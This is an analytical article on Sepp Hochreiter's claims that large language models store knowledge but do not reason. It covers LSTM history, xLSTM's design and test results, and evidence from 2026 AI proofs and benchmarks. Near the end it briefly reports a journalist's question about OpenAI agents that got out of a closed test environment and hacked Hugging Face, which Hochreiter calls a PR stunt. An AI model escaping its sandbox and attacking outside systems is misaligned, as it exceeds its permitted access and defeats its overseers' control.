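# Sepp Hochreiter on AGI claims and the limits of scaling language models

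## Who Hochreiter is and where he has stated his views

Josef "Sepp" Hochreiter, born in Bavaria in 1967, is a German computer scientist who heads the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, Austria. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber invented long short-term memory (LSTM), the neural network that much speech and language software used before 2017. In talks and interviews since 2024, he has argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, store knowledge well but are not general intelligence, and that making them larger has not advanced AI itself. His alternative is an architecture called xLSTM, which his company NXAI develops for industry.

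People listen to him on this subject largely because of a problem he analysed as a student.

### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the formula to find how much each weight contributed to that error. These contributions, one number per weight, form the gradient. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the whole process many times.

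Recurrent networks make the backward journey long. Such a network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps an internal state, which it updates at every step. Suppose the right guess at word 100 of a text depends on word 1. To learn that, the error signal has to pass back through about 100 updates, and by the chain rule of calculus each update multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 35% of the signal remains after ten steps. After a hundred steps, what remains is

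$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$

or roughly one part in 38,000. The weights that handled word 1 get almost no correction, and the network learns only from what it has just read. A factor slightly above one does the opposite damage: $1.1^{100}$ is about 13,800, and the corrections become wildly too large.

The signal usually shrinks, and a network with a single unit is enough to show why. Its state is $h_t = f(w\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new input, $w$ is a weight and $f$ is the function that squashes the result into a fixed range. Each step multiplies the signal by $w$ times the slope of $f$. For the logistic function, the S-shaped curve researchers commonly used at the time, the slope never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks at every step unless the absolute value of $w$ is greater than 4.

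Hochreiter set out this analysis in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) described both failures again. They wrote that exploding signals may make the weights oscillate, and that when signals vanish, learning over long gaps "takes a prohibitive amount of time, or does not work at all".

That paper, *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), also contained a remedy. An LSTM has memory cells whose content the network changes by addition:

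$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$

Here $c_t$ is the content of the cell, $z_t$ is the candidate for new content, and $i_t$ is an input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to control how much of the candidate is added. An output gate controls in the same way how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. As the error signal travels backwards along the cell, each step multiplies it by exactly 1, so it stays the same size over any number of steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this path the constant error carousel, and it allowed the network to learn connections across more than 1,000 steps.

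The first version of LSTM could not clear a cell. According to Wikipedia's *Long short-term memory*, Felix Gers added a forget gate $f_t$ in 1999, which multiplies the old content $c_{t-1}$ before new content is added. The network sets the gate at each step and can hold it near 1 for as long as the content is worth keeping, which avoids the decay that a gate stuck at 0.9 would bring back.

Computers and data sets took years to catch up with the idea. By the mid-2010s, LSTMs ran in Google's Android and Apple's iOS, according to the biography of Hochreiter by IEEE CAS, a society of electrical engineers. Invest in Austria, the country's investment agency, says in *NXAI top researchers in Austria develop solutions for industrial companies* that LSTM was the leading method in speech processing and text analysis until 2017.

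### Transformers, language models and AGI

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses an operation called attention to compare each token directly with earlier ones and work out which of them matter for it. It carries no state from step to step. Because word 100 can be compared with word 1 in a single operation, the error signal used in training doesn't have to pass back through every step between them.

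The larger advantage was practical, because a transformer handles all positions of a training text at once. An LSTM cannot process word 100 before it has finished word 99, so much of a modern graphics chip sits idle during training. With transformers, developers could train much bigger models on much more text in the same time, and within a few years transformers had replaced LSTMs in nearly all language work.

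The number of comparisons a transformer makes between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, from about half a million for 1,000 tokens to about 50 million for 10,000. Hochreiter lists this first among the transformer's disadvantages in his slides for *Closing the Gap Between Recurrent and In-Context Learning*. xLSTM, which returns to a recurrent design, tries to improve on transformers in this respect.

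A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, almost always a transformer, that learns to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of Austria is", it should produce "Vienna". Developers train it on a large share of the written internet, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Before the transformer, researchers built language models from LSTMs with the same goal of predicting the next word. One of Hochreiter's official biographies, on the page for *Modern Hopfield Networks* (Hochreiter, 2022), puts LSTM at the core of the first large language models. That is historically fair, though ChatGPT contains no LSTM.

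Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Since 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, the term has broadened somewhat to include that as well. The evidence that would count against a critic of scaling depends heavily on whether he means the older or the broader sense.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Broadly, it means AI that matches the full range of human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on the site of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as a system that can learn any mental task a typical human can, so the standard is what the system can learn, not what it already knows. Hochreiter also uses AGI to mean human-level ability, but his own research aims at what he calls "broad AI". In *Toward a Broad AI*, Hochreiter (2022)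 wrote that a broad AI transfers knowledge better, adapts better, reasons more abstractly and works more efficiently than the "narrow AI" of current applications. He also wrote that it "successfully performs any cognitive task", which would already make it AGI by the DeepLearning.AI definition.

Three years later, in February 2025, he set a lower bar for broad AI. He said it would not match human abilities and that doing so would require AGI, according to stol.it's *Forscher arbeiten an KI mit mehr Weltverständnis* ("Researchers work on AI with more understanding of the world"). His remarks on AGI since then are best read in this later sense.

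### His posts and his stake in an alternative

Hochreiter came to Linz in 2006 to lead the university's Institute of Bioinformatics. He has run the university's LIT AI Lab since 2017 and its Institute for Machine Learning since 2018. He received the 2021 Neural Networks Pioneer Award from the engineering association IEEE and Austria's Wilhelm Exner Medal in November 2025.

He also leads Bilateral AI, an Austrian research programme that combines neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. The programme has 33 million euros for five years, according to JKU's *AI Made in Austria*. About 19.8 million of that comes from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), and the rest comes from the participating institutions. The FWF's grant record, *Bilateral Artificial Intelligence*, gives the grant period as October 2024 to September 2029.

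Hochreiter also has a commercial interest in XLSTM. He founded NXAI in December 2023 with the company builder Netural X and Pierer Digital Holding, as Digitalisation World's *AI innovation hub launches in Europe* reported, and he has been its chief scientist since February 2024. *Millions for XLSTM* (2024), published by the Hannover Messe industrial fair, describes the firm's task as "to commercialise XLSTM". According to the legal directory Legal 500, the law firm bpv Huegel advised him on the founding and on the participation agreement, so he very probably owns part of the company.

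NXAI has needed money for some time. In the summer of 2023, before the company existed, Hochreiter asked 25 industry representatives for more than 100 million euros, but none would write a blank cheque. Pierer's firm, which had a representative there, then invested many millions. In late 2024, NXAI hoped to raise 100 million by the start of 2025. When Ertl (2026) asked about Europe's shortage of capital in *KI-Professor Hochreiter*, an interview for the Austrian daily *Kurier*, Hochreiter said NXAI was seeking investors for 50 million. He said Europeans hesitate, while Americans find the sum far too small and say it should be 500 million. He also said Google was assembling a team of 50 to rebuild and improve on NXAI's work. Later the same month, Judex (2026), in *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, an interview for the business magazine *trend*, raised the dilemma he would face if American investors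 offered a great deal of money for his inventions.

Hochreiter's scientific claims overlap almost completely with the sales case for his company, NXAI. If transformers are wasteful, the era of ever larger models has ended, and the next gains lie in small, fast models for factories and robots, then NXAI has the right product at the right time. NXAI put its seven-billion-parameter language model online while Hochreiter was giving his keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to Hannover Messe's *A large language model from Europe for the world* (2024). His three statements from August 2026 also came in a month when the company was looking for investors.

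His interest in NXAI does not make him wrong, and it cannot explain where his scepticism came from, because he voiced it before the company existed. In an interview with his own university about the 2021 award, JKU's *AI-Pioneer Prof. Hochreiter Presented with the "Neural Networks Pioneer Award"*, he said that AI lacks a human grasp of how the world works. The article on broad AI appeared in April 2022, about twenty months before NXAI existed. His comparisons between xLSTM and the transformer, however, come from the people who built xLSTM, so tests by outsiders count for more there.

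Hochreiter's interests are also mixed. In May 2026, the French language-model developer Mistral AI acquired Emmi AI, a start-up that grew out of NXAI, mostly in exchange for shares. Hochreiter told Ertl that "we" held a part of Emmi and now hold a corresponding part of Mistral, without saying whether he meant NXAI or himself. Either he or NXAI therefore profits if Mistral does well. The American companies that forecast AGI have a far larger financial stake in the opposite view from his.

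### The occasions

The statements examined here come from these occasions, in order of date:

- April 2022, *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine: Hochreiter's two-page article on broad AI. Full text.
- 28 November 2024, Austria, at an event titled "A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?": JKU's *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Abstract.
- December 2024, NeurIPS, Vancouver: NeurIPS's *Toward Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. Abstract, with a recording.
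- 12 February 2025, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk: Metacast's *Sepp Hochreiter* (2025). Recording of 67 minutes, with a transcript.
- 26 February 2025, launch of Bilateral AI, Linz: the report by the news agency APA on stol.it. Full text of a news report, in German.
- 19 November 2025, Exner Lectures, Vienna (announced in October): JKU's *Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Abstract.
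- 2 August 2026, *Kurier*: interview by Ertl. Full text, in German.
- 17 August 2026, University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, online: Maier (2026), in *Recording available*. Abstract, with a recording of 95 minutes.
- 25 August 2026, *trend*: interview by Judex. Full text, in German.

The abstracts are each one to three paragraphs long and give conclusions with hardly any of the reasoning behind them. Those from November 2024, December 2024 and November 2025 share their structure and many of their sentences, so they are effectively one statement that he revised over a year, and their agreement is not additional evidence. Small changes in wording between them can still be informative.

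In interviews, Hochreiter answers quickly, often on topics the journalist chose, and a newspaper may shorten what he said. The APA report mixes direct quotation with paraphrase, and only the sentences inside quotation marks are his own. German reporters put indirect speech into the subjunctive, so a sentence with *sei* or *könne* gives Hochreiter's view in the reporter's words.

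## Why he says language models store knowledge but do not reason

In the abstract of his November 2024 talk, which JKU published, Hochreiter wrote that LLMs "can be seen as sophisticated database techniques".

The comparison has some basis. Training leaves a vast number of facts in an LLM's weights, and someone who later asks for Austria's capital gets "Vienna" back. The storage itself is quite unlike a database, though. A database holds separate records, and a query returns the matching record or nothing at all. An LLM has no records. Its facts lie spread across the weights, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next,

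$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$

where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens so far. Some token always comes out, whether or not the training text contained an answer, so an LLM can be fluently wrong. It can also write things that nobody put in, which an ordinary database cannot. That gives a way to test the comparison. If it holds, LLMs should fail wherever the answer does not already exist in their training text.

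Hochreiter softened the wording within weeks. In the abstract for his December 2024 keynote at NeurIPS, he called LLMs "highly sophisticated knowledge representation techniques". By the time of his Vienna lecture a year later, which he announced in Wilhelm Exner Medal's *The Laureate's Lecture 2025* (2025), they were "powerful methods for knowledge representation". Knowledge representation is a branch of AI that studies how to record facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them. The later wording places LLMs inside AI, while "database techniques" places them nearer to office software. He gave no reason for the change, though the NeurIPS audience included many people who build LLMs. In all three versions, he credits LLMs only with holding knowledge.

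### Trees and plastic bags

The abstracts don't explain what LLMs lack. Hochreiter came closer to explaining it in February 2025, before the opening event for Bilateral AI at the university in Linz. A stol.it report paraphrases him as saying that chatbots cannot think logically and have no *Weltwissen*, or world knowledge. It also quotes him as saying that LLMs have "no sense that a tree also exists in reality" and know it only as a string of letters.

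Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. If a system learns words only from other words, it is unclear how any of them refers to a thing. Hochreiter's tree example is hard to test because he did not describe what a system that had the missing sense would do differently.

His other, more useful example is a self-driving car that meets a plastic bag blown onto the road and has to decide whether to drive over it or treat it as an obstacle. To decide well, he said, the system has to know that a thing the wind can carry is not very solid. This takes perception, some everyday physics and a short deduction, and he said "this understanding of the world is still missing". The example extends his complaint from LLMs to current AI in general, since the software that drives a car is not a chatbot. According to the reporter, he called today's systems very good at their specialities, such as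 writing text, driving or reading medical images, and useless beyond them.

Two weeks earlier he had discussed the subject on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The episode notes on Metacast summarise his view that reasoning is "a critical missing piece in current AI systems". They list program generation among the topics and include a reference to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This measure helps to clarify what storing without reasoning might mean. A table of the first million even numbers is long, but a program that prints them fits on one line. A system that has found the program can keep producing even numbers past the end of the table, which a system that has only stored the table cannot do.

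### Broad AI and the Austrian remedy

These complaints are older than ChatGPT. In his April 2022 article, Hochreiter summarised the standing criticisms of deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. They need too much data, adapt slowly when the task changes, make poor use of prior or world knowledge, and often fail in real applications after doing well on benchmarks. In the article's own terms, a broad AI would surpass current systems in:

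- knowledge transfer and interaction
- adaptability and robustness
- abstraction and advanced reasoning
- efficiency

His charge against LLMs is essentially that they lack the third item, and that their knowledge is of the wrong kind for the first.

Bilateral AI is Hochreiter's attempt to add the reasoning he says language models lack. According to stol.it, a positive evaluation could extend the programme from five years to ten, with 70 million euros in total. JKU's partners are the technical universities of Vienna and Graz, the research institute ISTA, the University of Klagenfurt and the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

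Thomas Eiter, a specialist in symbolic AI at TU Wien, set out the reasoning in slides for the FWF cluster. Symbolic methods give consistent, correct answers whose derivation people can inspect, but they require a lot of computation, handle images and sound poorly, and need a lot of engineering for each new application. Neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They learn from raw data and scale well, but existing knowledge is hard to build into them.

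Eiter illustrated the combination with a question about football. When asked who won the 2022 World Cup, ChatGPT answers Brazil. The bilateral system pairs the LLM with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as explicit links such as "Argentina, won, 2022 World Cup", and correctly answers Argentina.

The example is an odd fit for Hochreiter's argument, because naming a champion takes only the right fact, not logic, and he thinks LLMs are good at storing facts. The first ChatGPT could only guess the winner, since it had learned from text that ended in 2021 and the final took place in December 2022. It probably chose Brazil because Brazil was a favourite. Current chatbots get this right. The graph mainly adds reliability, because it either contains the fact or visibly lacks it.

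Eiter's list of what LLMs "cannot really" do is more helpful because it is specific enough to be disproved. It includes planning, spatial reasoning, verification, common sense, proper abstraction and learning from little data. He added that chain of thought, in which an LLM writes out intermediate steps before answering, is insufficient. The list is Eiter's, not Hochreiter's, but it gives an idea of where researchers in the programme expected LLMs to fail.

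### The proofs of autumn 2026

A proof of an open problem is by definition in nobody's records, which makes mathematics a hard test for the database comparison.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had worked for roughly 90 years on whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can develop a singularity, a point where the solution blows up, in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof, running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

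Four weeks later OpenAI published 372 more results, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are. Take a set of variables, each of which must receive one of $k$ labels, and a set of constraints that each link two variables. The constraints are unique in the sense that once one variable has its label, exactly one label for the other will satisfy the constraint. When all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find: try a label for one variable and follow the links. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns the slightly spoiled cases. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number of labels $k$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

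- instances in which at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints can hold together, from
- instances in which at most a fraction $\delta$ can.

NP-hard means, in practice, that nobody expects a fast method to exist. Even a very poor approximation is then out of reach.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) shared the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area usually encode each label as a long string of bits that a test can check by reading only a few of them. Researchers had relied on two such codes, the long code and the short code. The AI proof instead uses what she described as "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", in a construction she called crazy and recursive. She also found that the paper cites earlier results without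 explaining why they apply, and is so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove an even older problem, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) reported that day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Retrieval does not explain how the model produced a code that no one had thought of. The model surely recombined methods it had stored, as a sceptic can point out, but human mathematicians also recombine known methods. If a "database" can combine them into a proof that experts had failed to find for over twenty years, then calling the model a database does not rule out that it reasons.

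### ARC-AGI-3

Mathematics is still a narrow field with a huge written record. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI systems, is closer to what Hochreiter means by broad AI. Eiter credits the term "broad AI" to François Chollet, who also created the ARC tests.

Each game is turn-based and comes without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The organisers tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. An AI system therefore has to learn the rules from few attempts, because blind trial and error takes too many actions.

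ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results under two test setups and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model computes before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

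The setups differ in what the model can retain. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The difference is like giving an ordinary memory to a chess player who previously forgot everything after each move except what was on a slip of paper.

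TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which many reports compare, come from different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous increase. OpenAI had noticed the importance of memory before Astra came out, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect for Sol.

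Both of Astra's headline scores count against the claim that LLMs cannot abstract. The adapter provides continuity but no hints about the games. With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But Astra was more expensive than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

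Hochreiter's remark that AI systems are useless outside their speciality also looks wrong now. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects OpenAI's figures for Astra, which show that the same model that plays these games scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer.

### Reasoning, or the hybrid he asked for?

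Hochreiter's defenders can fairly reply that purely symbolic AI checked the Navier–Stokes and Unique Games proofs. Lean, the language used for the checking, requires every step of a proof to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program rejects the whole proof if any step fails. An LLM that writes for Lean joins a neural network to a logic system, which is the kind of combination Bilateral AI exists to build. Eiter had already listed translation into formal languages among the things LLMs do well.

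The record of errors supports this. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. If LLMs reasoned reliably on their own, the certificate would make no difference. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue more generally in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning, and that hybrid systems are the most promising way to achieve it.

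Hochreiter's programme was looking for hybrids from October 2024, well before the proofs, so he did not change his criteria in response to them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accuses sceptics of doing this in a "neverending shell game", where they dismiss each new feat as something nobody had doubted and name another that would convince them.

But a checker cannot find a proof. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are $10^{100}$ candidates. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need $10^{91}$ seconds, and only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. In these systems, the neural network chooses the promising moves. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, an unreleased model produced the Navier–Stokes proof before Astra formalised and verified it, though the agents may have run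 other programs during the search.

The hybrid account also does little to explain performance on ARC-AGI-3. The Provider Adapter contains no logic solver or knowledge graph, and Astra wrote the only symbols involved. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, rules and plans in its own algebraic shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2". It could run code only in a separate trial with a different setup, where it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a model of moving patrols. That trial does fit the idea of a hybrid, except that the neural network built the symbolic part.

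The claim that LLMs cannot think logically is false for the best models of late 2026, though it was easier to defend when Hochreiter made it in February 2025. The weaker claim that their reasoning is too unreliable to trust without a check still holds, and on that point his case for symbolic tools looks good.

### What nobody has tested

The plastic bag example requires knowledge of how wind moves things, which proving theorems does not. ARC Prize restricts its games to "core knowledge", basic notions that every player has, so experience of the world gives little advantage. The organisers write that the games, with their fixed rules and closed goals, do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

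A chatbot given a written description of the bag will very likely answer correctly, but Hochreiter could fairly call that retrieval, because sentences about bags and wind are common in training text. A proper test would show the system camera images of unfamiliar objects and check whether it acts on what their movement reveals about their weight.

AGI Society lists several proposed tests of physical competence, including the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It also cites the robotaxi company Waymo's published comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. These comparisons come closest to Hochreiter's example, but a crash rate does not isolate the judgement he had in mind, since a car that brakes for every bag may also crash very rarely. The results of 2026 neither strengthen nor weaken his claim about this sort of world knowledge.

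### His statements since

There are faint signs that Hochreiter's emphasis has shifted. The abstract of his August 2026 talk, on Maier's page, does not mention databases or knowledge representation, and it refers to language models only when it describes scaling "ever larger models on ever larger datasets". The shortcoming he now names is memory. He wrote that a robot needs a working memory of the current situation and an episodic memory of past experience, so that it can recognise a familiar context and adapt. The gap between Astra's two scores somewhat supports his point about working memory. However, the abstract is much shorter than his earlier ones, so he may have cut the sentence about databases to save space.

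Eight days after the talk, Judex published the interview in which Hochreiter said that AI does only what people teach it and has no will of its own. Judex had asked about OpenAI agents that got out of a closed test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Hochreiter called the story a pure PR stunt. He said that someone must have given the system internet access, and that if the prompt tells it to look for every possibility that helps achieve some result, it will output an answer, which a computer then carries out. His argument is about will, but it implies some ability to reason, because a system that gets out on so general an instruction has worked out steps that nobody gave it. The Navier–Stokes proof came out two weeks later.

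## xLSTM: how the proposed architecture works and what the tests show

Hochreiter's alternative to the transformer is xLSTM, short for extended long short-term memory. Like the original LSTM, it is a recurrent network, and his group designed it to fix the faults that had made the LSTM lose to transformers. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) name three of these faults in *xLSTM*. An LSTM struggles to replace a stored item when a better one comes along, each of its memory cells holds only a single number, and it trains slowly because it has to process text one step at a time.

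xLSTM has two kinds of cell, sLSTM and mLSTM, and developers stack layers of them in whatever proportion they like. mLSTM repairs all three faults but drops the feedback between cells, which sLSTM keeps.

### sLSTM: gates without a ceiling

The input gate of an LSTM lies between 0 and 1, so new content can never enter at more than full strength. In xLSTM the gate is an exponential, $i_t = \exp(\tilde{i}_t)$, which can grow as large as it needs to. An sLSTM cell keeps two running sums,

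$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$

$n_t = f_t\,n_{t-1} + i_t$

and its output is

$h_t = o_t\,\dfrac{c_t}{n_t}$

As in the LSTM, $z_t$ is the candidate for new content, $f_t$ is the forget gate and $o_t$ is the output gate. The new quantity $n_t$, the normaliser, sums the weights of everything stored so far, so $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of past candidates.

Suppose the forget gate stays at 1. The cell stores one value with weight $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and later a better one with weight $e^5 \approx 148$. The second value then carries 98% of the weight in the average, so the first has almost no effect even though it was never explicitly deleted.

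Exponentials soon become too large for the usual 32-bit number format, which cannot hold $e^{89}$. The network therefore tracks the largest exponent so far and subtracts it from the others. This shrinks $c_t$ and $n_t$ by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

The cells also feed back into one another. Each gate depends on the new input $x_t$ and on the previous outputs $h_{t-1}$ of the neighbouring cells, for example

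$i_t = \exp(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1})$

where $W_i$ and $R_i$ are learned weights. Pöppel and colleagues call this memory mixing. It comes at a price, because step 100 still has to wait for step 99.

### mLSTM: a matrix as memory

mLSTM gives up the feedback and stores a whole matrix $C_t$ in place of a single number. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, as a transformer does: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The key works like a label for the value, and the query looks up a label. The memory changes by

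$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$

$n_t = f_t\,n_{t-1} + i_t\,k_t$

and the network reads from it with

$\tilde{h}_t = \dfrac{C_t\,q_t}{\max(|n_t^{\top} q_t|,\,1)}$

before an output gate scales the result.

A small case shows how this works. Set all gates to 1 and store the value $(3,1)$ under the key $(1,0)$, then the value $(2,5)$ under the key $(0,1)$. The memory is now

$C = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&5\end{pmatrix}$

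and $n = (1,1)$. The query $(0,1)$ picks out the second column, the divisor is 1, and the answer is $(2,5)$, exactly what went in.

The two keys are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. In two dimensions, no third key can be perpendicular to both. If $(4,0)$ is stored under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same query returns about $(2.9, 2.8)$, a blend of the second and third values. Real memories have hundreds of dimensions and learned gates that can fade old entries, but they fill up in the same way.

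The gates of mLSTM depend only on the input, so a chip can process a training text in large chunks. This removes the LSTM's third fault, at least for this kind of cell.

### What a fixed memory saves and what it loses

xLSTM does the same amount of computation for every token, so its total computation grows in proportion to the text's length, while attention's grows with the square of the length.

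Storage differs even more. As a transformer writes, it caches the keys and values of every token so far. The memory of xLSTM 7B, the group's language model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights), takes up 134 megabytes however long the text is. In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) equate this with the cache of a similar-sized transformer after 128 tokens. After 131,072 tokens, that cache would be 1,024 times as large. Many newer transformers slow this growth by sharing keys and values within a layer.

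In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how long models took to produce their first token on a single chip. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, xLSTM models took 30 to 50% less time than transformers of equal size. With short prompts, the two took about the same time.

xLSTM gives up exact recall. A transformer can look up any earlier token because it keeps them all. In a test by Pöppel and colleagues, small models had to memorise up to 256 key-value pairs and return the right values on request. The transformer set the standard, and xLSTM did best among the other models. Larger models still have this problem. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding one sentence in a long text, a version of xLSTM 7B trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens averaged 20% on texts of 131,000 tokens. Llama 3.1, a transformer from Meta trained on texts of that length,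 did best.

### The language-model experiments

Most of the language tests come from Hochreiter's own group, many of whose members also work for NXAI.

In 2024 the group trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. At the largest size, xLSTM reached 8.89, against 9.14 for Mamba, a rival with a fixed-size memory, and 9.44 for a Llama-style transformer. On six tests of language understanding and common sense, xLSTM averaged 58.5%, Mamba 58.4% and the transformer 57.0%, so xLSTM's lead over Mamba nearly disappeared.

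The paper also turns a plain LSTM into an xLSTM step by step, training each version on 15 billion tokens. The plain stack of LSTM layers had a perplexity of 2,418, far too high for a usable language model. Adding shortcut connections around each layer, a standard part of modern networks, reduced it to 35.5, and a further change to the surrounding layers reduced it to 26.0. Exponential gates then lowered it to 17.7, and the matrix memory to 13.5. Hochreiter's new ideas thus halved the perplexity, but only after general advances in deep learning had made LSTM layers trainable at that depth.

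xLSTM 7B followed in 2025. The group trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens with 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It wrote text about 50% faster than Mamba models of similar size, but its answers were middling. On a public leaderboard of six tests it averaged 26.0%, ahead of Llama 2 (24.1%) and behind Llama 3.1 (27.5%), the Mamba-based Falcon Mamba (29.0%) and the Chinese transformer Qwen2.5 (37.9%). Beck and colleagues put this down to training data with too little mathematics and code. That is plausible, since Qwen's lead over other transformers was just as striking, but nobody has trained an xLSTM on Qwen's data to find out.

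The scaling-law study is better evidence because it trained both architectures on the same data with the same recipe. It covers 672 training runs, 380 of xLSTM and 292 of a transformer modelled on Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For any given amount of training computation, xLSTM had a lower loss, which measures error in predicting the next token.

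The exponents are less favourable. Beck and colleagues fitted the loss $L$ to the computation $C$ with

$L = \lambda\,C^{-\eta}$

At 22 training tokens per parameter, $\eta$ was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, so ten times the computation cuts the transformer's loss by 10.9% and xLSTM's by 10.3%. If both trends continued, the transformer would eventually catch up, though such a small difference in $\eta$ could be noise. The largest run used $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and leading developers very probably train with at least a hundred times as much.

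The study also compares xLSTM with an older model, Llama 2, which dates from 2023. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, and hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. Both save computation, so xLSTM's lead over a current design would probably be smaller.

### Does any of this bear on intelligence?

xLSTM's advantage is mostly in how much computation it needs. In the scaling-law study, the best xLSTMs and transformers have similar loss at the same size, so a parameter does about as much good in either. The study suggests that xLSTM reaches a lower loss with the same total computation because each step uses less, which leaves more for extra parameters.

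State tracking is the basis for the argument that xLSTM can do something transformers cannot. It means keeping a correct running record of something that can change with each input. The simplest case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. This takes only one bit of memory, which starts at "even" and flips at each 1. But changing any digit reverses the answer, so it doesn't help to pick out the few most relevant tokens, which is what attention does well.

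mLSTM has a different difficulty with parity. To flip a stored value, an update has to multiply it by −1, and the forget gate of mLSTM is never negative. *M²RNN* (2026) sets out this limit for linear recurrent networks in general. sLSTM escapes it because its gates react to the previous output, so the same input can have opposite effects in the states "odd" and "even".

Pöppel and colleagues tested this with small two-block models on artificial languages, using a scale on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. In the arithmetic task, the model must compute the remainder of a sum without brackets.

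| Model | Parity | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sLSTM only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sLSTM and mLSTM, half each | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| mLSTM only | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Llama (transformer) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The original LSTM does this as well as any newer model. The ability comes from feedback between cells, which xLSTM retains only in its sLSTM blocks.

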